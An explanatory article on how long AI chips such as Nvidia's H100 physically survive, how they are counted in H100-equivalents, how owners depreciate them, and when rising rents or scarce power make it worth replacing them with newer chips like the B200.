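# How long AI chips last, what they are worth, and how to count them

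## What it means to value and count AI chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its chips graphics processing units (GPUs), after the graphics chips they descend from. Google designs its own line, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, puts the 2022 release price of Nvidia's H100 at $34,000 in its guide *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, the P100, cost $5,700, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

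People ask how long an AI chip lasts because a chip can run for years without a fault while newer machines get so much cheaper per calculation that its owner would do better to switch it off. The chip's resale price, its value in the owner's accounts and the amount it adds to counts of the world's computing power all depend on its age, but each changes in a different way and at a different speed.

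### Chips, servers and generations

An accelerator needs other hardware to work. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, draws up to 700 watts and usually goes into a server with four or eight H100s. The server also contains ordinary processors, which send work to the accelerators, and network hardware that connects it to other servers. Google attaches four TPUs to each host machine and links as many as 9,216 into one "pod". Each of Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems is a whole rack of 72 GPUs. The racks also need storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land.

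Anyone who quotes a price or lifespan has to specify what it applies to, such as a chip or a complete server. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that a complete eight-GPU H100 server sold for about 38% more than its GPUs alone. The gap is larger for electricity, where *AI Chip Sales*, the open Epoch AI database that the documentation belongs to, estimates that a data centre typically draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

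Nvidia names its chip generations after scientists, and since 2020 it has released a new one about every two years. Feldman (2017), in *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU*, reported the launch of the Volta generation and its V100 chip in May 2017. According to You and colleagues, the Ampere generation's A100 first shipped three years later, in June 2020, followed by the Hopper generation's H100 in late 2022 and the Blackwell generation's B200 in late 2024. An upgraded Blackwell chip, the B300, followed in mid-2025 and was outselling the B200 by the end of that year.

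NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May 2026 that Rubin, its newest platform, was moving into full production. Rubin's first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October, brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). An H100 that entered service in early 2023 was among the newest chips on the market at the time, but is two full generations behind at the end of 2026.

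### One unit for different chips

Ten thousand H100s and ten thousand TPUs are different amounts of computing power, so anyone who wants to add them together needs an exchange rate. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), a chip's peak computing speed divided by that of one H100. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second, because AI developers now commonly use numbers of that length both to train models and to run them. For any group of identical chips:

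H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the peak speed of Google's TPUv7, also called TPU7x, as 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion for the H100. According to a footnote, that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and the speed without it is half as high, or 1,979 trillion. Dividing 4,614 by 1,979 gives 2.33, so one TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and a full pod of 9,216 counts as about 21,500. Overlooking the footnote would give a ratio of 1.17 and halve the estimate of Google's computing power.

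The choice of 8 bits usually makes little difference to comparisons between chips, because halving the length of the numbers tends to double every chip's speed. An exception is Google's older TPU v5p, which Google lists at 459 trillion floating-point operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so it counts as 0.46 of an H100 at 16 bits but 0.23 at 8 bits. (Epoch AI also accepts 8-bit integer speeds, so its own figure for the v5p may be higher than 0.23.) US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which Epoch AI defines as peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the format.

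All these speeds come from chip specifications, and Epoch AI itself calls H100e an imperfect proxy. A working chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6 times. The larger figure comes from a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. If the index is right, newer chips do more agentic inference per H100e than older ones, so counting in H100e overstates the older chips' relative capacity for this work.

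Nvidia's own comparison points the same way. In an April 2026 benchmark that Nvidia cites, a B200 produced a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for about $0.02, against $0.09 for an H100. The hardware doesn't account for all of that 4.5-fold gap, because the two chips ran different software at somewhat different speeds per user. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making the newer chip look better.

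The advantage of H100e is that it doesn't change with chip prices, electricity bills or accounting policy. An H100 counted as one in 2023 and still counts as one in 2026. Two people with the same list of chips will get the same total.

Compute accounting means recording how much computing power exists, where it is, who owns it and who uses it, in a common unit such as the H100e. It records ownership and use separately, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* makes clear, because AI developers often run their models on somebody else's chips.

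### Four questions about one fleet

Suppose a company bought 10,000 H100s in early 2023 at $30,000 each, for a total of $300 million. That price is realistic. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. You et al. put the price closer to $30,000, based on Nvidia's revenue. In March 2024, analysts estimated $25,000 to $40,000. Buyers reportedly faced a widespread shortage in 2023, so an early customer may well have paid more than the average.

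The $300 million covers chips only. The 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers at eight per server, and a 38% premium for complete servers would add about $114 million. At full load the chips draw 7 megawatts, or perhaps 14 including supporting equipment. This is now a small installation by industry standards. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre in September 2024, at 100,000 H100e, ten times the size of the example fleet.

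At the end of 2026, one can ask whether these chips still work, whether they are profitable to run, what they would sell for, and what their book value is (the value recorded in the owner's accounts). The answer to one question does not determine the others. A chip that works perfectly may earn less than it costs to power and house, while a chip with a book value of zero may still earn hourly rent. In a shortage, a used chip may even sell for more than its book value.

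People who argue about "chip lifespan" often shift from one of these questions to another. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes such an exchange. Its author had argued that the chips may last significantly less time than their owners' accounts assume, a worry shared by the investor Michael Burry and others. An Nvidia spokesperson responded by pointing to the secondary market, where older chips are sold for use in other data centres. That reply is about resale, and it supports the accounts only if buyers pay enough for the old chips, which the existence of buyers does not establish.

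"Life" itself has at least four meanings here:

| Kind of life | Starts | Ends | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical life | When the chip enters service | When it fails for good and nobody repairs it | A single chip |
| Economic life | When the chip enters service | When running it no longer pays, whether or not it works | A chip in a particular place and use |
| Frontier life | When the maker releases the design | When a developer last uses the design to train one of the largest models | A whole chip design |
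| Accounting life | When the chip is ready for use | When the years over which the company spreads its cost run out | A class of equipment in one company's accounts |

The table omits market value, what a buyer would pay today, because it is a price on a given date, not a length of time. It depends mostly on how much economic life the buyer thinks the chip has left.

Frontier life is the easiest of the four to measure from outside, since developers publish their models. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, then measured the time from each chip design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. For the five designs from the V100 onward that were no longer used at the frontier, the median was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. These figures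 are slightly high because models are published weeks or months after training ends. But the sample of five recent designs, besides being small, probably understates how long designs can last, because it excludes any that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months and may still be in use.

Frontier life starts when a chip design first ships, regardless of when a particular owner bought the chip. The H100 began shipping by October 2022. If its frontier life matches the median, it ended around September 2026, both for the example fleet and for an H100 bought new in 2025. These chips can still be used after that, because most AI work is not training one of the ten largest models.

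Accounting life is different again, because the company estimates it, within the rules. Under the usual method, the company charges an equal part of the cost each year. Assume that the owner of the example fleet charges a full year for 2023 and expects nothing from selling the chips at the end. The book value (cost less the charges so far) of the same chips then depends on the estimated life. With a three-year life, the owner charges $100 million a year, and the book value reaches zero at the end of 2025 and stays there. With a five-year life, the charge is $60 million a year, and $60 million remains at the end of 2026. With a six-year life, the charge is $50 million a year, and $100 million remains on that date.

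The fleet comes to 10,000 H100e under any of these lives, as long as all its chips are still in service. That is less than a thousandth of the world stock, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. A fleet's book value, whether zero or $100 million, does not show how many of its chips still run.

### Who needs the answers

Investors look at accounting life first because it directly affects reported profit. The owner of the example fleet would have reported $50 million more in pre-tax profit in 2023 with a six-year life than with a three-year one, from the same business. Investors would rather know the chips' economic life, but no company can look that up.

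Lenders care more about market value, at least when the chips are collateral they may have to sell. They are likely to play a larger part in the business. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to draw on savings or raise money elsewhere.

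Forecasters start by counting chips. To estimate how much AI the world's chips could serve, Epoch AI imagined running one capable open model on every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 in existence at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs. A forecaster can mostly ignore wear in chips that new. But a forecaster who also counts A100s from 2020 has to judge how many still run and whether their owners will keep paying for the electricity.

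An old chip matters to export-control officials as long as it adds to what a rival can do. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that with access to Hopper chips, Chinese laboratories could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones at 50% higher cost. It also argued that such sales would add to China's computing power rather than merely replace domestic chips. On that view, a chip can still be worth controlling after it is no longer at the American frontier. The 50% estimate applies to one moment, though, and changes with each new generation of chips.

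Designers of AI treaties would need nearly all of these figures at once, and from parties with a reason to distort them. A state that had agreed to limit its computing power could report chips as worn out while still running them in another building. An inspector who found 9,000 H100s where the records list 10,000 would have to judge whether 1,000 failures in four years is plausible. That depends on how long the chips physically last, which can't be determined from their market price or the owner's accounts.

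## How long a chip keeps working

Owners rarely publish how often their accelerators fail permanently. They publish a lot about how often faults interrupt training jobs, and readers can easily mistake those figures for counts of dead chips.

### Interruptions and dead chips

Many faults are much milder than the unrepaired failure that ends a chip's physical life. Restarting the program clears some of them, and resetting the chip or rebooting the server clears others. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering quickly from faults, gives the example of an error in a GPU's fast memory that the hardware contains. The error kills the running program, but the GPU can start a new one without a reset.

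A plain restart fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Some of the remaining failures don't involve a dead chip either. On a research system called Delta, operators reset the whole server when a GPU needs a reset, according to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025). Delta lost about 320 GPU-hours of useful work to GPU errors, 91% of it to the longest-lasting 5% of errors.

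*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) studies two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s. It calls a hardware error permanent if a vendor has to repair or replace something. Even permanent errors include more than dead chips, because the broken part may be a cable or a network card, and a repaired GPU is put back into use.

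The GPUs in a large training job usually work in lockstep, so when one stops, they all stop and go back to the last saved state. The more GPUs a job uses, the more often this happens. In Meta's A100 clusters, eight-GPU jobs averaged 47.7 days between failures, while 1,024-GPU jobs averaged 7.9 hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. If each recovery takes 10 minutes, the job spends more than half its time recovering.

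Dividing such counts by the number of GPUs and scaling up to a year gives a death rate only if every failure counted destroyed a chip. Shilov (2024), in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, did this calculation for the training of Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, the job had 419 unexpected interruptions, including 148 from GPU faults and 72 from GPU memory. Shilov treated all 220 as lost chips and arrived at about 9% a year. The table below shows the same calculation for several other clusters, including one with 504 GPUs where *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days. Where a source counts servers, the calculation assumes eight GPUs in each.

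| Cluster | Events counted | Events per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 H100s (Llama 3) | All unexpected interruptions | 17 |
| Meta, 16,384 H100s (Llama 3) | GPU and GPU-memory faults | 9 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | All interruptions | 10 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | GPU and GPU-memory faults | 3 |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | All failures | 29 |
| Meta, 16,000 A100s | Infrastructure failures in large jobs | 30 |
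| Meta, 8,000 A100s | Infrastructure failures in large jobs | 11 |
| Unnamed cluster, 504 GPUs | All failures | 22 |

Meta's larger A100 cluster had a failure rate almost three times that of the smaller one, which uses the same kind of server. These failures include lost network links and file systems that didn't load, so the rates aren't GPU death rates. The larger cluster does seem to have lost GPUs faster, since Kokolis and colleagues found that engineers swapped them about three times as often there, perhaps because its jobs worked them harder. Over one year, the larger cluster's failure rate moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug caused one of the rises, and a handful of servers with bad network links caused another. A third followed the introduction of a new health check, which probably exposed an existing fault.

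One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from corrupted calculations, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Another 39 came from operating system faults, which a reboot typically fixed.

That job gives the most useful figures because Salpekar and colleagues break down its 678 interruptions by cause. Faults in GPUs and their memory account for 214, or about 3 per 100 GPUs a year. Another 122 involved devices on the server's internal connections, including some GPUs, and counting all of them raises the rate to about 5. The number of chips that died is probably lower, although the count misses any that failed between jobs.

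Failure rates are much higher when counts include more kinds of hardware. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Repair makes such rates manageable, because at 5% a month a fleet that scrapped everything that failed would lose about 45% of its equipment in a year.

### From a failure rate to a surviving share

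The simplest model of chip failure assumes that a working chip is equally likely to fail at any age. The number of failures then shrinks along with the number of chips left, which gives an exponential curve:

surviving share = exp(−rate × years)

The average life under this model is one divided by the rate. For the example fleet of 10,000 H100s, with no replacements:

| Failure rate | Average life | Working after 1 year | After 4 years | After 8 years |
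|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 33 years | 9,700 | 8,870 | 7,870 |
| 9% a year | 11 years | 9,140 | 6,980 | 4,870 |
| 30% a year | 3.3 years | 7,410 | 3,010 | 910 |

The lowest rate is close to the GPU-only count for Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The middle one is Shilov's figure for Llama 3, from an article about an anonymous claim that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. The highest comes from GATE, an economic model. If an inspector found 9,000 of the 10,000 chips after four years, the annual rate would be 2.6%.

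Shilov multiplied the 9% annual failure rate by three to get a loss of about 27% over three years. The formula gives 24%, which is lower because a chip that has already failed can't fail again. The difference is small at this rate, but at 30% a year, multiplication would give an impossible loss of 120% over four years.

A bigger problem is that real failure rates change with age. Engineers often draw the rate as a bathtub-shaped curve. It starts high as defective parts and bad installations fail, stays low for some years, and rises again as parts wear out. The early drop can be steep. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a new cluster of thousands of GPUs where engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring problems. Anyone who annualised the rate from the first weeks would have predicted that the whole cluster would fail within months.

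Wear-out produces the opposite error. A common way to model it is the Weibull curve, which adds one number to the formula:

surviving share = exp(−(years ÷ scale)^shape)

With a shape of 1, this is the constant-rate model again. A shape below 1 describes early failures, and a shape above 1 describes wear-out. As an illustration, with a shape of 3 and a scale of 8.1 years, about 8,870 of the example fleet's chips still work after four years, the same as at a constant failure rate of 3% a year. After eight years, about 3,830 still work on the wear-out curve, compared with 7,870 at the constant rate. Someone who counted the working chips only once, after four years, at the end of 2026, could not tell the two curves apart. The Llama 3 figures cover only 54 days, so they are even weaker evidence about failures in year six.

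### The GPUs that failed on Titan

The best-documented fleet of ageing GPUs was in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It ran for almost seven years, from 2012 to 2019, with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's records.

*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Titan supercomputer at first had about one GPU failure a week, compared with a projected one a day. That is roughly 0.3% of its GPUs a year. Failures began to climb in the second half of 2015, and at the peak, after three and a half years of service, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. A forecast based on the first two years would have been too low by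 a factor of more than 80. Over a full year, the peak rate would have taken out 23% of the machine's GPUs.

A manufacturing fault on the card that carries the GPU caused the failures, and the GPU chip itself was sound. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the study, the fault was in a resistor on the circuit board that was being corroded by silver sulfide. Hotter and more heavily used cards failed more often. Cards near the top of a cabinet, farthest from the cold air, failed sooner and more often than those below.

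Oak Ridge could not replace every card because Nvidia no longer made the K20X. By July 2017, it had found or commissioned enough cards to replace about 9,500. It chose which ones to replace using an Nvidia model based on age, location and heat. The 9,500 new cards then had about one failure a day in total, while the 9,188 old ones had five. Those are annual rates of about 4% and 20%, though they include errors after which a GPU could still work. On average, a job using 4,000 cards would have a failure every 11 hours on old cards and every 57 hours on new ones.

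### How one machine became a global rate

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI could change the world economy, and it needs a rate at which computing power disappears. Its appendix takes 0.3 a year from Titan alone. The reasoning is short: Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and the failure rate is one divided by the average life. In the model, the world's stock of computing power then changes each year as follows:

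change in stock = new computing power − 0.3 × existing stock

One divided by 2.8 is 0.36, but the rounding matters much less than the other problem, which is that 2.8 years can't be the average life of a Titan GPU. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023, with Ostrouchov as a co-author) reanalysed the records. It counts 19,319 GPUs in the original batch, which Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed and 15,099 had not failed when their records ended, either because someone removed them or because Titan shut down.

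The 2.8 years is probably the average age of the cards that failed. Averaging only those cards is like estimating human life expectancy from people who died before 50, which gives an answer below 50 however long everyone else lives.

Under the constant-rate model, the correct estimate is the number of failures divided by the total time that all the GPUs spent in service. With 4,220 failures in more than 100,000 GPU-years, the rate is about 4% a year. The total includes service by the newer cards, few of which failed, so the rate for the original batch alone was perhaps 5 or 6%. Early replacement also lowers the estimate, because Oak Ridge removed the cards most likely to fail next. But even counting all 9,500 replaced cards as failures gives less than 10% a year, a third of GATE's rate.

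A constant failure rate of 0.3 a year is far off from the published survival curves. At that rate, 41% of the cards would have lasted three years and 17% six years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the curves for the coolest third of the machine as showing more than 95% still working at three years. At six years, survival in that third ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on a card's position. The hotter cards did worse, and no constant rate fits them well because their failures clustered around three and a half years.

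Titan's replacement cards were certainly more reliable, but their full lifespan is unknown because most were still working when the machine shut down in the summer of 2019. GATE's appendix adds that replacements from 2017 lasted much longer, often beyond three years, but a card installed that year could have run on Titan for at most a little over two and a half years. Only replacements from 2016 could have passed three.

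*GATE* is also unclear about what the 0.3 covers. The main text describes it as physical wear and obsolescence together, but the appendix derives it from failures alone. An obsolete GPU performs as many operations a second as it did when new, so it leaves the stock only when its owner stops running it. Titan's failure records don't cover that decision. A rate of 0.3 could still be a fair guess at how fast owners retire old chips, but it would need different evidence.

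### What carries over to newer chips

H100s are unlikely to have the corroding resistor that failed in Titan, but they could have another fault shared by many boards. If chips fail independently at 3% a year, the formula gives 1,130 failures in the example fleet after four years, and the actual total would typically differ by only about 30. A flaw in one cheap part, common to every board from the same production run, could add thousands of failures. Titan's flaw took more than two years to appear, and at the end of 2026 the oldest H100s have been in service for only about four years.

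Memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, at 23%. A production study that *Leto* cites found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on A100s. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which explains most of the difference. But newer GPUs are better at containing errors, so more errors end in a restart and fewer disable the hardware. Errors can therefore become more common while the rate of permanent failures stays steady or even falls.

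For the example fleet, a permanent failure rate of around 3 to 5% a year fits this evidence best. That would leave between 8,200 and 8,900 of the original chips working at the end of 2026. A rate of 9% would require nearly every GPU-related interruption in the Llama 3 job to have permanently disabled a chip, which seems very unlikely because many such faults clear with a restart or reset. At 30%, about 7,000 of the fleet's chips would have failed by now, and the evidence from Titan and Meta's clusters doesn't support a rate that high.

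A building may hold more working chips than the original chips that survive, because owners replace failures. An owner who starts with 10,000 H100s and replaces each failed one under warranty or from a stock of spares still has 10,000. But once the manufacturer stops making a part, replacements run short just as the old fleet starts to need more of them, as happened with Titan.

### Fleets that have run for years

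Several operators have used accelerators for far longer than three years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that France's Jean Zay supercomputer uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years, keeping them busy 85–94% of the time. The GPUs then move to lighter work for several more years. The assessment therefore spreads the emissions from manufacturing the machine's 1,456 H100s over ten years. Jean Zay installed those H100s only in 2024, so the ten years are a projection from how long earlier equipment lasted.

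Microsoft's Azure cloud was still renting out V100s about seven and a half years after the chip's launch. Google has reported running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, as Goedecke notes. By then, the first A100s were more than five years old.

These examples show that accelerators can survive more than three years of heavy use, but they are much weaker evidence of how many do. The eight-year-old TPUs still in service are the ones that didn't fail, and Google's statement doesn't give the number of the same age that it has scrapped. Full utilisation means only that the remaining chips are busy, which could be true even if half the original fleet had gone. A cloud service can stay open for years while technicians replace its dead GPUs, and a server that is still in use may contain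 replacement parts. The fleets that companies mention may also be unrepresentative, because companies have more reason to mention the ones that aged well.

To calculate a failure rate from a long-lived fleet, one needs to know how many chips it started with and how many it lost. Goedecke found one such report in an anonymous comment on the forum Hacker News, about an academic cluster that had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. That rate, at most 3.7% a year, agrees well with the estimate from Meta's 32,000-GPU job, though an anonymous comment is weak evidence.

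Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory ever had to replace them in large numbers. Titan could also have kept running. According to Goedecke, Oak Ridge closed it because the money and maintenance effort would achieve more on newer hardware.

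## How long a chip is worth running

Owners of AI chips must decide how long to keep running them, as Titan's owners did, and the decision depends on prices more often than on faults. A chip's economic life depends on what it earns, what it costs to run, and what else could use its electricity and floor space.

### The retirement rule

An owner should keep a chip running as long as

hourly revenue − avoidable costs > power used × what a newer chip would earn per kilowatt

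Hourly revenue is the rent multiplied by the share of hours in which somebody pays it. A company that runs its own models on the chip can use the price of renting the same capacity elsewhere instead of rent. Avoidable costs are those that stop when the chip does, such as electricity, repairs and technicians' time. The $30,000 that the owner of the example fleet paid for each H100 in 2023 isn't an avoidable cost, because it has already been spent. Book value is excluded from the rule for the same reason.

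The right-hand side covers what the owner gives up by leaving an old chip in place. For a newer chip in the same space:

earnings per kilowatt = (hourly revenue − avoidable costs − purchase cost per hour) ÷ power used

The newer chip's purchase cost counts here because the owner hasn't spent it yet. If the answer is negative, or if no newer chip can go into the space, the right-hand side is zero and any chip that covers its avoidable costs should stay on.

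The rule leaves out the resale price. An owner with a good offer may sell a chip that still earns more than it costs to run, but the buyer will presumably run it too, so the sale doesn't end the chip's economic life.

### Why the electricity bill doesn't retire an H100

If an H100 uses 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and supporting equipment, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, then powering it costs about 10 cents an hour. The 1.3 kilowatts is slightly less than double the chip's 700-watt rating.

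In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals with neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 4% of the $2.74 rent. Electricity would have to reach about $2.10 per kilowatt-hour to cost as much as the rent.

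Other avoidable costs are harder to estimate. Allowing $0.20 an hour for them brings the total to $0.30. IREN, a company that owns data centres and rents out GPUs, reported a gross margin of 86% on its AI cloud, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. As a rough check, costs at that margin would be $0.38 on a rent of $2.74, though some of them probably continue when a chip is off.

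That leaves $2.44 an hour, or about $21,000 a year for a chip in constant use. If 8,500 of the example fleet's 10,000 chips still work at the end of 2026, the owner can earn about $180 million a year from them after running costs, compared with the $300 million it paid for the whole fleet.

Even much older chips pass this test. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found a median posted price of $1.06 an hour in November for the oldest group of GPUs on the market. Posted prices don't prove that anyone is renting, but $1.06 is far above the cost of the electricity.

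Bitcoin mining rigs soon stop being worth running because their revenue falls close to the electricity bill. *Depreciation* (2025), from DSHR's Blog, cites an estimate that rigs had an economic life of only 16 months because more power-efficient ones kept arriving. The Bitcoin network pays out the same number of coins however many rigs compete for them, so each new rig takes income from the old ones. AI customers, by contrast, pay for the computation itself, and so far their demand has kept growing.

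### The same kilowatts with a B200

For the replacement calculation, we assume that a B200 uses 2 kilowatts on the same basis. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of the slightly newer GB300s, or about 2.1 kilowatts each.

The purchase price is less certain. IntuitionLabs (2026) puts a B200 at $30,000 to $50,000. The midpoint plus 38% for a complete server, the premium estimated for the H100, is about $55,000. An owner who borrows that amount and repays it over five years at 10% interest, slightly above the 6 to 9.5% that IREN says it has paid to finance GPUs, pays $1.66 an hour. Electricity and other running costs add $0.36, so the B200 has to rent for more than $2.02 an hour to make a profit.

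The H100's $2.44 an hour works out to $1.88 per kilowatt. To match that on 2 kilowatts, the B200 has to earn $3.75 an hour after all its costs, which requires a rent of about $5.77, or 2.1 times the H100's. Without the purchase cost, the required rent would be $4.11, or 1.5 times the H100's. Comparing chips only on efficiency ignores the purchase cost, so it leads owners to retire old chips too early.

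The reported rent for a B200 depends heavily on the source. The table uses three pairs of rents, each from a single source so that the two chips are at least roughly comparable. One pair comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The other two are prices at Nebius, a neocloud, as *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026) reported them in early December. Nebius's spot price applies to capacity that nobody has booked and Nebius can take back at any time.

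| Rents used | H100 rent | B200 rent | H100 earnings per kW | B200 earnings per kW before purchase cost | B200 earnings per kW after purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis index, about April 2026 | $2.82 | $3.68 | $1.94 | $1.66 | $0.83 |
| Nebius list price, December 2026 | $4.50 | $8.50 | $3.23 | $4.07 | $3.24 |
| Nebius spot price, 30-day average | $1.34 | $3.12 | $0.80 | $1.38 | $0.55 |

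At the spring prices, the owner should keep the H100 even if the B200 is free. At Nebius's list prices, the two chips come out equal, and at its spot prices, keeping the H100 is better only because the owner would have to buy the B200. These comparisons assume that both chips are always rented.

The trend is against the H100 because rents for the B200, which could take its place, have risen faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that H100 rents had gone up 35% since January and B200 rents 120%.

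Replacing an H100 with a B300 may already pay. The B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At 2.1 kilowatts and an H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, replacement would pay if a B300 with its share of a server cost less than about $96,000. At the advertised H100 rent of $3.53, the limit drops to about $53,000. The real price is probably between those limits, so whether replacement pays depends on which rental index one trusts.

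The calculation is also partly circular, because working out when the old chip stops being worth running requires an estimate of how long the new one will be. If the B200 is worth running for only three years, its purchase cost rises to $2.52 an hour and the rent it needs to displace an H100 rises from $5.77 to about $6.64. Rapid progress can therefore keep old chips in place for longer. An owner who fills a hall with B200s today also can't fill it with something better next year. The neocloud CoreWeave (2026) says one customer got 4.8 times as many tokens per second from a Vera Rubin rack as from a GB200 rack. The gain per kilowatt is smaller because a Rubin rack draws more power, but it is still a reason to wait.

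### Scarce chips, scarce power and weak demand

Of these three conditions, scarce power ends an H100's life soonest at current prices, provided that the owner can buy newer chips and the building can support them. It can then make sense to replace an H100 that still earns more than $2 an hour after costs, because a newer chip would earn more from the same power. When chips are scarce or demand is weak, the H100 is worth running until it no longer covers its running cost of $0.30 an hour.

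**When chips are scarce**, an owner who switches off an old chip has nothing to put in its place, so the right-hand side of the rule drops out. Rents are also high. SemiAnalysis found in spring 2026 that GPU capacity rented without a contract had sold out for every type of chip, and that customers had booked everything due to come online until August or September. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the same rates as two or three years earlier. IREN later said it had contracted H100s at double their original price.

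Shortages of other parts have the same effect. When memory prices jumped in early 2026, server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or dropped new installations. Higher server prices make replacement more expensive, so the chips already in place are worth running for longer. If such conditions lasted, many H100s would break down before they became unprofitable to run.

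**When power is scarce**, each old chip takes up power that a newer one could use. The 13 megawatts that 10,000 H100s need could instead run 6,500 B200s, which would cost about $360 million to buy. CoreWeave had 1.7 gigawatts of power active at the end of September 2026 and 4.6 gigawatts under contract, so most of the power it had arranged wasn't yet available.

IREN signed one five-year contract at $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment and a shorter one at more than $40 million. H100s rented at $2.74 an hour bring in about $18.5 million a year per megawatt. If the chips under IREN's contracts cost as much per kilowatt as the B200 above, buying them costs about $7 million a year per megawatt. After that cost, the five-year contract leaves less than the H100s would earn, while the shorter one leaves far more. But the shorter contract ends before the owner has paid for the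 chips, so the owner then has to find another customer. An owner short of power could reasonably keep its H100s if the alternative were the five-year contract, and scrap them if it were the shorter one.

High rents make replacement easier here because the new chip's purchase cost is smaller relative to the rent. To displace an H100 that rents for $1 an hour, a B200 has to rent for about three times as much, but only 1.9 times as much if the H100 rents for $4.50. A boom therefore keeps old chips in use while nobody can get new ones, but speeds up their replacement once new chips arrive and there is nowhere else to plug them in.

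**When demand is weak** and halls have spare room, the H100's rent would have to fall by 89%, from $2.74 to $0.30, before it no longer covered the chip's running costs. There were some signs of slack in late 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November. New American export rules left data centres in Asia with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese firms. H100s were available at Nebius for the minimum spot price of $0.79. Even that price covers the running costs if customers rent the chip about 40% of the time.

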